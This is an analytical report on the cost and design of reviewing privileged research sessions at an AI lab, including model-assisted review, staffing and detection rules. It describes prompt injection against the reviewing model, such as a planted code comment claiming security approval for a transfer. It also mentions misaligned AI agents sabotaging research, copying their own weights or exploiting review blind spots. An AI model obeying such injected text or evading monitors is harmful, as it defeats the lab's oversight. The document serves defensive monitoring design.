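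| What the model reads | Tokens per session | Cost per session | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 150,000 | $0.48 | $24,000 |
| Video, one frame every five seconds, half of them skipped as unchanged | 1.1 million | $3.47 | $173,000 |
| Video, one frame every five seconds | 2.2 million | $6.94 | $347,000 |
| Video, one frame every second | 10.8 million | $35 | $1.7 million |

Reading every transcript once would therefore cost less than most full-time salaries. Reading each one five times for a thorough investigation would cost about $120,000. Video costs at least seven times as much as text in these examples, which is another reason to start with the transcripts.

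The price is the weakest assumption, because it comes from one older model and combines input with output, which providers usually price higher. A job that is mostly reading should cost less per token, while a stronger model might cost several times more. An AI developer would probably run the model on its own hardware and use its own computing power instead of paying a provider. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the transcripts would cost $240,000 a year. The time people spend on sessions that the model wrongly escalates is likely to be a bigger expense.

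### Wrong summaries and hidden instructions

A wrong summary can do more harm than no summary. If the model writes that the researcher "saved averaged measurements to a shared folder", the reviewer may never open the transcript, which would show that the file holds part of the weights. The usual remedy is to make the model cite its evidence. Ndichu and colleagues also recommend cross-checks between models and mandatory human review. Citations help a reviewer catch an event that the summary misdescribes, but not one that it leaves out.

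Ordinary software should therefore list every file write, transfer and network connection, and the model should have to explain each one before it can close the session. For the variable "out", an adequate explanation would give the size and contents of the file. If the model can't find them, the session should go to a reviewer. A second model may help less than the lab hopes. AIDA's judge correctly overturned 31 verdicts, but all 31 were false alarms, and it never caught an attack that the first agent was going to close.

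People under review can also hide instructions in text that the model will read, which is called prompt injection. For example, a researcher could add a code comment saying that security has approved the transfer and the reviewer should treat it as routine. Wei and colleagues list prompt injection among CORTEX's weaknesses. Researchers at an AI lab would be unusually good at it, because they know how models fail and may have a copy of the reviewing model to practise on. The same weakness applies when an AI agent runs the session instead of a person.

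The lab can make crude attempts to mislead the model risky. It can run the review twice, with and without the comments and printed text, and send the session to a person if the verdicts differ. It should separately flag any text that seems to address a reviewer. Fixed rules outside the model should escalate every large transfer to an unapproved destination, whatever the model concludes. Misleading variable names and plausible but fake experiments are harder to defend against, because legitimate code contains names and experiments too. The researcher also writes the stated purpose, so the model should use a version that the project lead has approved.

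### Do people defer to the machine?

Human review is a weak safeguard if reviewers just accept the model's verdict. A Russian trade article by Antipov (2026), *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, reports that analysts who were shown a model's "safe" label on an alert missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without it. If the same ratio held for session review, a reviewer who misses 30% of harmful sessions unaided would miss 90% of those the model labelled safe. One figure from a trade article is weak evidence for that estimate, but it is a good reason for a lab to run the experiment on its own reviewers.

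*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) also found that misplaced trust in a model's confidence score increased missed attacks, but in a simulation with no people. It represented trusting analysts by a rule that escalates only alerts scoring at least 0.7, instead of 0.5. Raising the threshold can't reduce the number of missed attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how real analysts behave.

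Other studies find that people work better with AI help. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* reports that analysts who used a product from Dropzone AI were faster and more accurate. Their investigations became less complete from one scenario to the next, but only half as much as those of analysts without it. Ndichu and colleagues describe a Microsoft trial with 149 novices, in which the company's AI assistant made them about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. Both studies tested a vendor's own product, and Microsoft's wasn't blinded.

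These results are compatible with Antipov's, because a model that is usually right can raise average accuracy while making people worse at catching its mistakes. A lab cares most about the rare session in which the model is wrong about a theft, and such sessions barely affect the average. One remedy is to hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. This takes longer, since the reviewer can't start from the model's conclusion, but the lab could limit it to a random share of sessions.

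### Protecting the reviewing model

The recordings may show unreleased research, passwords and the layout of the lab's defences, so the reviewing model needs at least as much protection as the sessions it reads. Citrix's product sends the material to whatever compatible AI service the customer connects, and Citrix says it doesn't collect that data itself. An AI developer probably wouldn't want to send its research sessions to a competitor's service. It could instead run a model inside the protected network, and the model needn't be large. With AIDA's method, Qwen3.5 9B, a model with nine billion parameters that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1's score on 300 alerts. Size was a poor guide to performance, since a model with 120 billion parameters did much worse.

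If the lab uses one of its own models, some of the people under review may be able to alter it. The lab should freeze the version it uses for reviews and let only a few people change it or its instructions. The model should not be the only reviewer of those people's own sessions.

The summaries are sensitive too. A spy would have trouble finding anything in 150,000 hours of video, but could easily learn about the lab's research from a searchable summary of every session. A lab that keeps projects in separate compartments should run a separate copy of the model in each and store the summaries there, although this has the same drawback as giving each compartment its own human reviewer.

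Researchers will also want to know what else the lab does with the summaries. Citrix's product can report how long a user was idle or using "distraction" apps. If managers used the same system to judge productivity, researchers would have more reason to avoid being recorded, so the lab should rule out that use in writing.

### What security staff say about AI

Several vendors surveyed security staff about AI in the autumn of 2026. The most detailed survey came from Swimlane, a security automation vendor, which questioned 500 security workers and leaders in the US and UK in August and September, all at organisations that already used AI. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 47% named greater capacity as one of AI's two biggest effects, and 43% spent less time on repetitive work. However, analysts also told Swimlane that they now spend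 more of the day reviewing AI output, according to *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026).

*SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 92% of survey respondents were confident they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. The survey didn't test this, and people who miss an error usually don't know they missed it. Respondents seem less sure about their teams. About one in five chose excessive reliance on AI as their main worry, more than chose any other.

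Of the respondents, 62% said AI was helping them develop their skills and 24% said it was limiting them, but job satisfaction had improved for more than 90% of each group. A manager therefore can't use satisfaction to check whether reviewers are still learning. Zorz points out that junior analysts usually learn what normal activity looks like from the repetitive cases that AI now handles. A session reviewer who saw only escalated sessions would lose the same chance to learn.

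Leaders were more likely than practitioners to say their organisation used AI extensively in security (74% compared with 49%). The two groups came from different organisations, so the gap doesn't prove that leaders overestimate how much their own teams use AI.

An October survey for Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, found that only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI, according to *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026). *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?* (Sandle, 2026) reports from the same survey that almost half of organisations were using or piloting AI agents for threat intelligence, though leaders were reluctant to give them unrestricted autonomy. The figures may differ because the second includes pilots.

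In November, Dropzone AI reported that 39% of its respondents used AI in full production. It also reported that 55% of alerts go uninvestigated, according to *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026). Prophet Security's August survey put that figure at 28%. Both companies sell AI that investigates alerts. *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, found analysts still spent 68% of their day on triage and gathering data by hand. The surveys suggest that AI is removing some dull work but not yet replacing human judgement. They don't measure how many attacks people and models miss.

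### Checking what the model closes

If a model reads every session, reviewers have two jobs. They investigate the sessions that the model escalates, and they check a random sample of those it closes. The chance of catching a given harmful session is:

r·s + (1 − r)·f·s

Here r is the model's recall, s is the reviewers' sensitivity and f is the share of closed sessions that they read. With 90% recall, 70% sensitivity and a 2% sample, the chance of detection is about 63%, compared with 1.4% from random review alone. Escalated sessions account for almost all of that, and the sample adds only about 0.1 percentage points. Raising recall to 100% would add seven points, but raising the reviewers' sensitivity to 90% would add 18. Even with an excellent model, the lab would need reviewers who investigate carefully.

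The sample of closed sessions is useful mainly for measuring what the model misses. Suppose the model escalates 1,000 sessions, and reviewers confirm that 300 of them involve files saved to unapproved folders. The reviewers also read 1,000 random sessions from the 49,000 that the model closed and find six more cases. Each sampled session represents 49 closed ones, so the model missed an estimated 294 cases and caught about 51% of the total (its recall). If reviewers overlook the same share of cases in both groups, their errors don't affect the recall estimate. The estimate of missed cases is rough because it depends on only six cases, and the true number could be between about 110 and 640.

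The lab should mix the sampled sessions that the model closed with escalated ones, and hide the summaries at first, so that reviewers don't know which are which. The sample also gives new reviewers regular practice with normal research. In serious cases, reviewers may need help with unfamiliar code, which a model could explain after they have noted their first impressions. Analysts already use models this way. Ndichu and colleagues describe a ten-month study of 45 analysts in which 31% of requests, the largest share, were for help understanding, analysing or writing commands.

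Thefts are too rare for a random sample to show how many the model misses, so the lab has to measure that with its planted test sessions. If the model escalated 45 of 50, its recall on the theft methods in those sessions would be about 90%, give or take eight percentage points. Human reviewers would remember the sessions, but the lab can clear the model's memory between tests and rerun all 50 after every change to the model or its instructions. The lab should keep some of the sessions from the people who tune the system, who might otherwise raise its score without making it better at catching thieves.

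## What would meaningful review cost an AI lab, and what lowers the cost?

If a model reads every session, people still have to investigate the sessions it escalates and check a sample of those it closes. The number of people the lab needs depends on what it wants the reviews to achieve. A lab that says it reviews privileged sessions could have one analyst with a dashboard or 125 people watching video all day.

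### What counts as meaningful

A review programme is meaningful if the lab sets targets for coverage, reviewer sensitivity, delay and the power to act, and can show that it meets them. The example lab might choose these:

| Target | Example | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Reviewers open every flagged session and a random 2% of all sessions | Compare the list of sessions with the log of who opened each recording |
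| Reviewer sensitivity | Reviewers recognise at least 70% of planted test sessions | Plant the sessions and count |
| Delay | Reviewers reach a verdict on each flagged session by the end of the next working day | Compare the time of the flag with the time of the verdict |
| Power to act | The reviewer on duty can suspend access without asking a research manager | Run a drill and time it |

Companies that sell alert analysis already work to two such targets. *An Outsourcing Model for Alert Analysis in a Cybersecurity Operations Center* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2020) describes contracts that set a deadline for each batch of alerts and limit how many real threats analysts may wrongly dismiss.

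Falling short on one target can undo success on the others. Suppose software flags 90% of thefts and reviewers recognise 70% of those, so the lab detects 63% of all thefts. If half of these detections come after the copying has finished, and in a fifth of the remaining cases nobody with authority to suspend access answers the phone, the lab stops only about 25% of thefts.

The power to act is the cheapest target to meet because it requires a policy, not a new employee. A researcher suspended by mistake might lose a morning's work. In a discussion of dual authorisation that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST asks organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people's approval when public safety depends on an immediate response. By the same reasoning, a lab could require two people's approval to release weights but let one person suspend access.

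### The staffing formula

The number of full-time reviewers is:

reviewers = (hours recorded × coverage ÷ playback speed) ÷ viewing hours per reviewer + (alerts × handling time) ÷ viewing hours per reviewer

We assume that each reviewer is scheduled for 1,750 hours a year and spends 1,200 of them, or 4.8 hours per working day, viewing recordings or investigating alerts. The rest goes to breaks, training, meetings and paperwork.

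The best official US figure for reviewer pay is the median annual wage of information security analysts, which was $129,180 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table applies that wage to the example lab's 150,000 hours of recordings.

| Task | Hours a year | Reviewers | Salaries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch everything in real time | 150,000 | 125 | $16.1 million |
| Watch everything at four times speed | 37,500 | 31 | $4.0 million |
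| Read every transcript, at 23 minutes each | 19,200 | 16 | $2.1 million |
| Watch a 2% sample in real time | 3,000 | 2.5 | $323,000 |
| Read the transcripts of a 2% sample | 383 | 0.3 | $41,000 |
| Investigate 504 flagged sessions, at half an hour each | 252 | 0.2 | $27,000 |
| Keep one seat filled day and night | 8,760 | 5 | $647,000 |

The 504 flags come from the earlier assumption of 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The salary figures exclude benefits, equipment and office space. Adding a guessed 40% for these would raise the cost of watching everything in real time to about $23 million.

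The cost of catching one harmful session depends heavily on the method. If reviewers recognise 70% of the harmful sessions they watch, watching video in real time costs about $4.6 million in salaries for each one caught, whatever share of sessions they cover. Reading every transcript costs about $590,000, and investigating flags costs about $8,600. The figure for flags excludes the software and assumes a detection rate that looks optimistic given the tests of behaviour analytics. Still, a lab that wants to catch thieves should pay for flag investigations first. The random sample has only a 7% chance of catching any of five thefts, and is mainly useful for measuring what the software misses.

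The last row uses rostered hours, because someone can be on duty without viewing anything. Five people could keep the seat filled, but it would take more than seven if someone had to be viewing recordings at all times. The person on duty would spend only about 3% of the time on the 504 flags. A lab that already has a security operations centre could instead train its night staff to freeze suspicious transfers and leave the judgement to a reviewer in the morning.

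Round-the-clock cover is also a fixed cost. A lab with 20 researchers would need a tenth as many reviewers for every other row in the table, but would still need five people to keep one seat filled.

### Reviewers who understand the work

The official wage may be too low, because a session reviewer also has to understand machine-learning research. If such reviewers cost three times as much as a security analyst (another guess), the team reviewing all the flags and a 2% video sample would cost about $1 million a year instead of $350,000.

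The lab could save money by using both security analysts and researchers for review. Shah, Ganesan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Tradeoffs Between Throughput, Quality, and Cost of Alert Analysis*, point out that the quality of alert analysis depends on a team's mix of expertise levels. If security analysts handled all the flags and consulted a researcher for half an hour on one in five, the researchers would spend only about 50 hours a year on them. But an analyst who doesn't understand the code may not know which sessions to ask about, so the lab should plant some test sessions that look harmless to anyone without research experience.

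Every reviewer is another person with sensitive access. Each researcher in the example produces 750 hours of recordings a year, so watching everything in real time takes five reviewers for every eight researchers, however small the lab. That would increase the number of people who see the research by 63%. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that algorithmic insights can leak through something as simple as a visible screen, and they recommend reducing both the number of places that hold such insights and the number of people who know all of them. Keeping an archive of screen recordings makes both harder.

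Compartments make the problem worse. If the lab divides its research into eight compartments and wants two cleared reviewers for each, so that one can cover when the other is away, it needs to clear 16 people to do less than three people's work. They could review part-time alongside other jobs in the same compartment, but then they would be judging close colleagues.

### Which assumptions matter most?

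Watching a 2% sample in real time and investigating 504 flags takes 2.7 reviewers. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Favourable value | Reviewers | Unfavourable value | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the random sample | 0.5% | 0.8 | 10% | 12.7 |
| Playback speed | Four times | 0.8 | Real time | 2.7 |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 2.5 | 10% | 4.6 |
| Handling time per flag | 10 minutes | 2.6 | 60 minutes | 2.9 |
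| Viewing hours per reviewer | 1,400 | 2.3 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| AI agent sessions per human session | None | 2.7 | 100 | 23.5 |

The number of agent sessions affects staffing most, followed by coverage. The number of hours a reviewer can work each day makes little difference. If the lab reads transcripts instead of watching video, it needs only about 0.5 reviewers. The false-positive rate then matters much more, because raising it from 1% to 10% more than quadruples the staff.

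Little is known about how long it takes to check a flag. Uetz and colleagues know of no model, accepted in practice, for estimating this time for an alert. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026), a cost model of security operations centres, assumes that the time depends on the security alert's severity. Nobody seems to have measured how long checks of research sessions take. This uncertainty hardly matters at 504 flags a year but would matter a great deal at 50,000.

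A lab should also measure how much its reviewers finish, because the number of staff can be misleading. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) estimates staffing and output using only the times when security jobs were opened and closed. In its data on software vulnerabilities, the number of active staff stayed near 110 while output fell from about 33 jobs a day to 14. A lab could do the same calculation with the times of its flags and verdicts.

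### Why a fully loaded team falls behind

The staffing formula gives the minimum number of reviewers needed to keep up with the average flow of flags. A lab that hires exactly that many will usually have a backlog, because flags don't arrive evenly. Five may come on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and a reviewer can't use Monday's spare time to investigate Tuesday's flags.

Queueing theory shows how quickly this gets worse. If flags arrive at random and one reviewer takes the same time over each, the average wait before a review begins is:

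wait = review time × load ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

Load is the share of the reviewer's viewing time that the flags take up. For half-hour reviews, the results are:

| Load | Flags per working day | Average wait, in viewing hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 7.7 | 1 |
| 90% | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 25 |

At 95% load, the average flag waits about one working day. Adding less than half a flag per day raises the wait to about five working days, by which time a thief may have finished. Review times also vary in practice, which makes the waits longer. A single reviewer who has to reach a verdict by the end of the next working day should probably stay below 90% load.

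Real operations centres often run much closer to capacity. In *Adaptive Alert Management for Balancing Optimal Performance among Distributed CSOCs*, Shah, Ganesan and colleagues simulated three centres, using inputs from earlier research and conversations with people who run such centres. One centre has ten analysts, who spend 80% of their time on alerts and take 15 seconds over each. They can handle 1,920 alerts an hour, and about 1,915 arrive, so the load is 99.7%. Shah and colleagues explain that more spare capacity would leave analysts idle, which is not customary. A queue of 1,175 alerts counts as normal at this centre, and the limit is 4,350.

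With so little spare capacity, even a short disruption can cause a long backlog. If one analyst misses an eight-hour shift, about 1,500 extra alerts build up, and the team, which can clear only five extra alerts an hour, would need 12 days to catch up. But in the simulation, a disruption such as a surge in alerts or an absence occurs about once every six days at each centre. The analysts can recover only because they have another 20% of their time in reserve, normally for training and reports. If they used that time for alerts, they could clear the 1,500 in about three hours. A manager who fills the reserve with routine alerts removes the team's main protection against a backlog.

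The researchers also trained software to move alerts between the three centres. It performed better than rules that moved alerts only once a centre was in trouble, because it moved smaller batches more often. In a lab with strict compartments, a reviewer cleared for one project may not be allowed to read another's sessions. Such a lab can't balance work this way, so it needs spare review capacity in each compartment.

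Hiring outside analysts by the hour is another way to handle surges. In the outsourcing paper, Shah and colleagues argue that an in-house team is too expensive when demand is uncertain, and propose a large pool of vetted analysts who work for up to 12 hours at a time. That may suit a company that monitors ordinary networks for many customers. An AI lab would have to show unreleased research to temporary staff who also work for other companies, so it would do better to employ its own reviewers and pay for some idle time.

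### AI agents

All of these figures could soon be too low, because AI agents can also run experiments, and their sessions need review for much the same reasons as researchers' sessions do. Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 draft mainly for a lab close to fully automating AI research, with models that write and run their own experiments. They treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider threat, although their first version has no measures specific to it. Such a model might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the lab.

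Suppose the example lab's agents run 100 sessions for every human one, or five million a year. At the same 1% flag rate, they would add 50,000 flags a year, or 200 per working day. Reviewing each flag for half an hour would require 21 more reviewers and $2.7 million in salaries. The ratio of 100 is an assumption, and the load scales in proportion to it. Ten agent sessions per human session would require two more reviewers, and 1,000 would require 208.

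Hiring exactly 21 reviewers would repeat the mistake described above. They could handle just under 202 flags a day. If one left and the lab took six months to hire and vet a replacement, about 1,000 flags would pile up, and the full team would then need more than two years to clear them. With 25 reviewers, the flags would take up 83% of the team's capacity, and the team could lose one or two people without falling behind.

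A lab with only three reviewers for these flags would leave 86% of them unopened. Ndichu and colleagues describe how overloaded analysts cope, for example by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity and trusting the tool's scores too much. Skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots, and an AI agent with access to the review policy might too.

A random sample doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of sessions. Reviewing 2% of agent sessions would mean reading 100,000 transcripts, which would take 32 reviewers if the transcripts were as long as those of human sessions. But one reviewer could read 1,000 random transcripts in about four months, and that sample could show whether a common fault affected more than about 0.3% of sessions.

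In some ways, agents are easier to review than people. An agent works through text, so its transcript can be complete, and the lab can automatically attach the agent's assigned task to it. Many agents may run the same code, so one investigation could settle hundreds of flags. If the 50,000 flags came from 2,500 distinct patterns, and each pattern took half an hour to investigate, one reviewer could almost keep up. The lab should still check a few sessions from each pattern, because a theft might begin with the same 50 steps as a harmless experiment.

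The lab can also pause an agent when it is flagged, until someone has reviewed the flag. This is more practical than pausing a human researcher, who would resent waiting overnight to find out whether a file could be saved, but it still stops the research and may leave expensive hardware idle. A pause also makes the delay target less urgent, because the harm can't continue while the flag awaits review.

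Having a language model close the flags may not save money, even though machine reading costs so little. Casoria and colleagues simulated the finances of using language models in operations centres and found most arrangements unprofitable. Only very accurate models with low set-up costs and little uncertainty about their performance were profitable. The amount of work the model did without an analyst mattered most. In the most favourable conditions, full autonomy raised the justifiable set-up cost for the best models from about 10% of the centre's existing operating costs to between 80% and 90%. Eliminating the penalty for redoing the model's mistakes raised it only to 20%.

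At the example lab, human sessions alone produce too few flags for a model to save much labour, so a model would mainly increase coverage. With 50,000 agent flags, a model that closed 90% of them by itself would save the work of about 19 reviewers. But Casoria and colleagues assume that the quality of finished work stays at the human level. If the model wrongly closed the flag on a theft, the loss could far exceed the 19 salaries saved.

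### Fewer interactive sessions

Reducing the number of interactive sessions leaves less to review. The SL5 draft takes this furthest by dividing the protected network in two. Systems that need direct access to the most sensitive weights, including those for training, fine-tuning and studying a model's internal workings, run inside weight enclaves, each within a single building. The draft's ban on interactive coding and its rule on tested and signed code apply there. Outside the enclaves, researchers can try out ideas quickly, even with code that hasn't been through full human review. AI agents also run their experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments with limited privileges.

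Under this rule, the researcher who wanted to compare a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests couldn't open a notebook on the unreleased model. They would have to write the experiment outside the enclave, try it on a less sensitive model, and submit a script. This could slow research badly, because every small change to the code would need another test and signature.

The ban also shifts some human work from reviewing recordings to checking scripts. If a script replaced each of today's 50,000 sessions and took half an hour to check, the lab would need 21 people, as many as for the agent flags. If each researcher submitted one script a week, or about 10,000 a year, four people could check them all. These checks would be more useful than reviews of recordings because they happen before any harm is done.

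The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. If the weights take up one terabyte and no more than 10 gigabytes can leave each day, a thief would need at least 100 days to copy them out. Reviewers would have weeks to catch the theft, so the lab would not need them on duty around the clock. The limit would make large training runs harder, because any transfer above it has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

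A milder option is the narrower interface that RAND suggests, which would let researchers request measurements without reading the weights. If it replaced 70% of the example lab's sessions, 15,000 would remain, and fewer than five reviewers could read every transcript for about $620,000 a year in salaries. A large AI company could easily afford that. The change would be hardest on researchers with unusual ideas, who would have to either apply for one of the remaining sessions or wait for somebody to extend the interface.

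### Purposes, transcripts and a second person

Reviewers need to know what a session was for, but asking researchers to write down a purpose each time can take far more time than it saves. At five minutes per session, the lab's researchers would spend almost 4,200 hours a year on it, or more than two full-time jobs. If a stated purpose saved reviewers ten minutes on each of 504 flagged and 1,000 sampled sessions, it would save only about 250 hours.

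It would be better to have researchers write one purpose for each line of work. If they start something new every four weeks and spend ten minutes describing it, the total falls to about 430 hours. They could then confirm with one click that a session belongs to that work and write a new purpose only when it doesn't. The description would be less precise, so the lab might still ask for a separate purpose when a session involves copying weights.

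Searchable transcripts save far more time. Reading the transcripts of a 2% sample takes 0.3 reviewers, compared with 2.5 for watching the video in real time. However, researchers lose some freedom, because the transcript is complete only if they use tools that the lab can log. Anyone who prefers a graphical program or an unapproved terminal has to give it up or accept video recording. The lab also has to maintain the logging, and a fault in it could interrupt everyone's work.

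Having a second person present is much more expensive. If someone sat beside the researcher for every session, the lab would need as many people as it would to watch all the recordings in real time. Covering only the riskiest 1%, or 500 sessions, would take 1.25 people. The second person can stop a theft in progress, but researchers face delays and inconvenience because both people have to be free at the same time.

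Requiring a second person to approve only the dangerous step is often enough. If the lab's researchers make ten sensitive transfers a day and a colleague spends five minutes checking each, the checks take about 210 hours a year. NIST suggests rotating such duties to reduce the risk of collusion. The SL5 draft requires at least one of the two people who authorise an operation on weights to be a custodian vetted to the highest level. But five-minute approvals can become automatic, so the lab should occasionally submit a fake request that the approver ought to refuse.

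### Better detection rules

Improving the flagging rules can save reviewers time with little disruption to research. *Ruling the Unruly* examined 30 million alerts from two customers of a commercial operations centre over 390 days, during which the centre reported only 42 incidents. A small minority of the rules caused most of the unnecessary work, while about 80% of the rules that fired raised less than one alert a day.

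The researchers derived six design principles from the noisiest rules and asked one of the centre's experienced analysts to rewrite some of those rules to follow the principles. Over 27 days of live use, the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the originals, a 98% cut from roughly 6,300 alerts a day to about 130. On a standard test dataset, the rewritten rules still detected the same successful attacks.

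The table shows how a lab might apply five of the principles. The measured effects come from comparisons of similar rules, some of them in very small groups. The sixth principle, which concerns where in the network traffic a rule looks for a match, had no significant effect.

| Principle | Effect on unnecessary alerts | Equivalent rule for sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the harmful act itself, not something that merely tends to accompany it | 78% fewer in one group | Flag weights in an unapproved folder, not work after 22:00 |
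| Limit repeated alerts | 99% fewer in one group | Raise one flag for a copied model, not one for each of its 400 files |
| Alert only if the action succeeds | 36% fewer in one group | Flag completed transfers and ignore blocked ones |
| Make exceptions for known harmless activity | No significant effect | Exempt a scheduled conversion to an approved folder |
| Match general features to catch variants of an attack | More in three groups | Flag any program that copies weights, not just the usual command |

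A lab shouldn't follow the third principle. Failed attacks from the internet are so common that an operations centre can reasonably ignore most of them. But if a researcher tries to send weights to an outside address and gets blocked, reviewers should talk to them, even if the explanation turns out to be a typing error.

The last principle involves a trade-off, because a general rule catches more methods of theft but also flags more honest work. For human sessions, the lab can review the extra flags because it starts with only two flags per working day. For agent sessions, it could use the general rule to group similar sessions and have people investigate one or two from each group.

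The lab also shouldn't delete rules just because they rarely fire. Ten of the 42 incidents in *Ruling the Unruly* were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. Rules that rarely fire take almost none of reviewers' time, so the lab should concentrate on rewriting the few noisy ones.

A 98% cut would reduce the 50,000 agent flags to 1,000, which would take less than half of one reviewer's time. The lab shouldn't count on a cut that large, because the experiment covered only noisy network rules, and an anomaly score has no explicit rule to rewrite. Even halving the flags would save ten reviewers, or about $1.3 million a year in salaries. Before switching, the lab should run both the old and new rules on past recordings and planted test sessions, and have someone read a sample of the sessions that only the old rules flagged.
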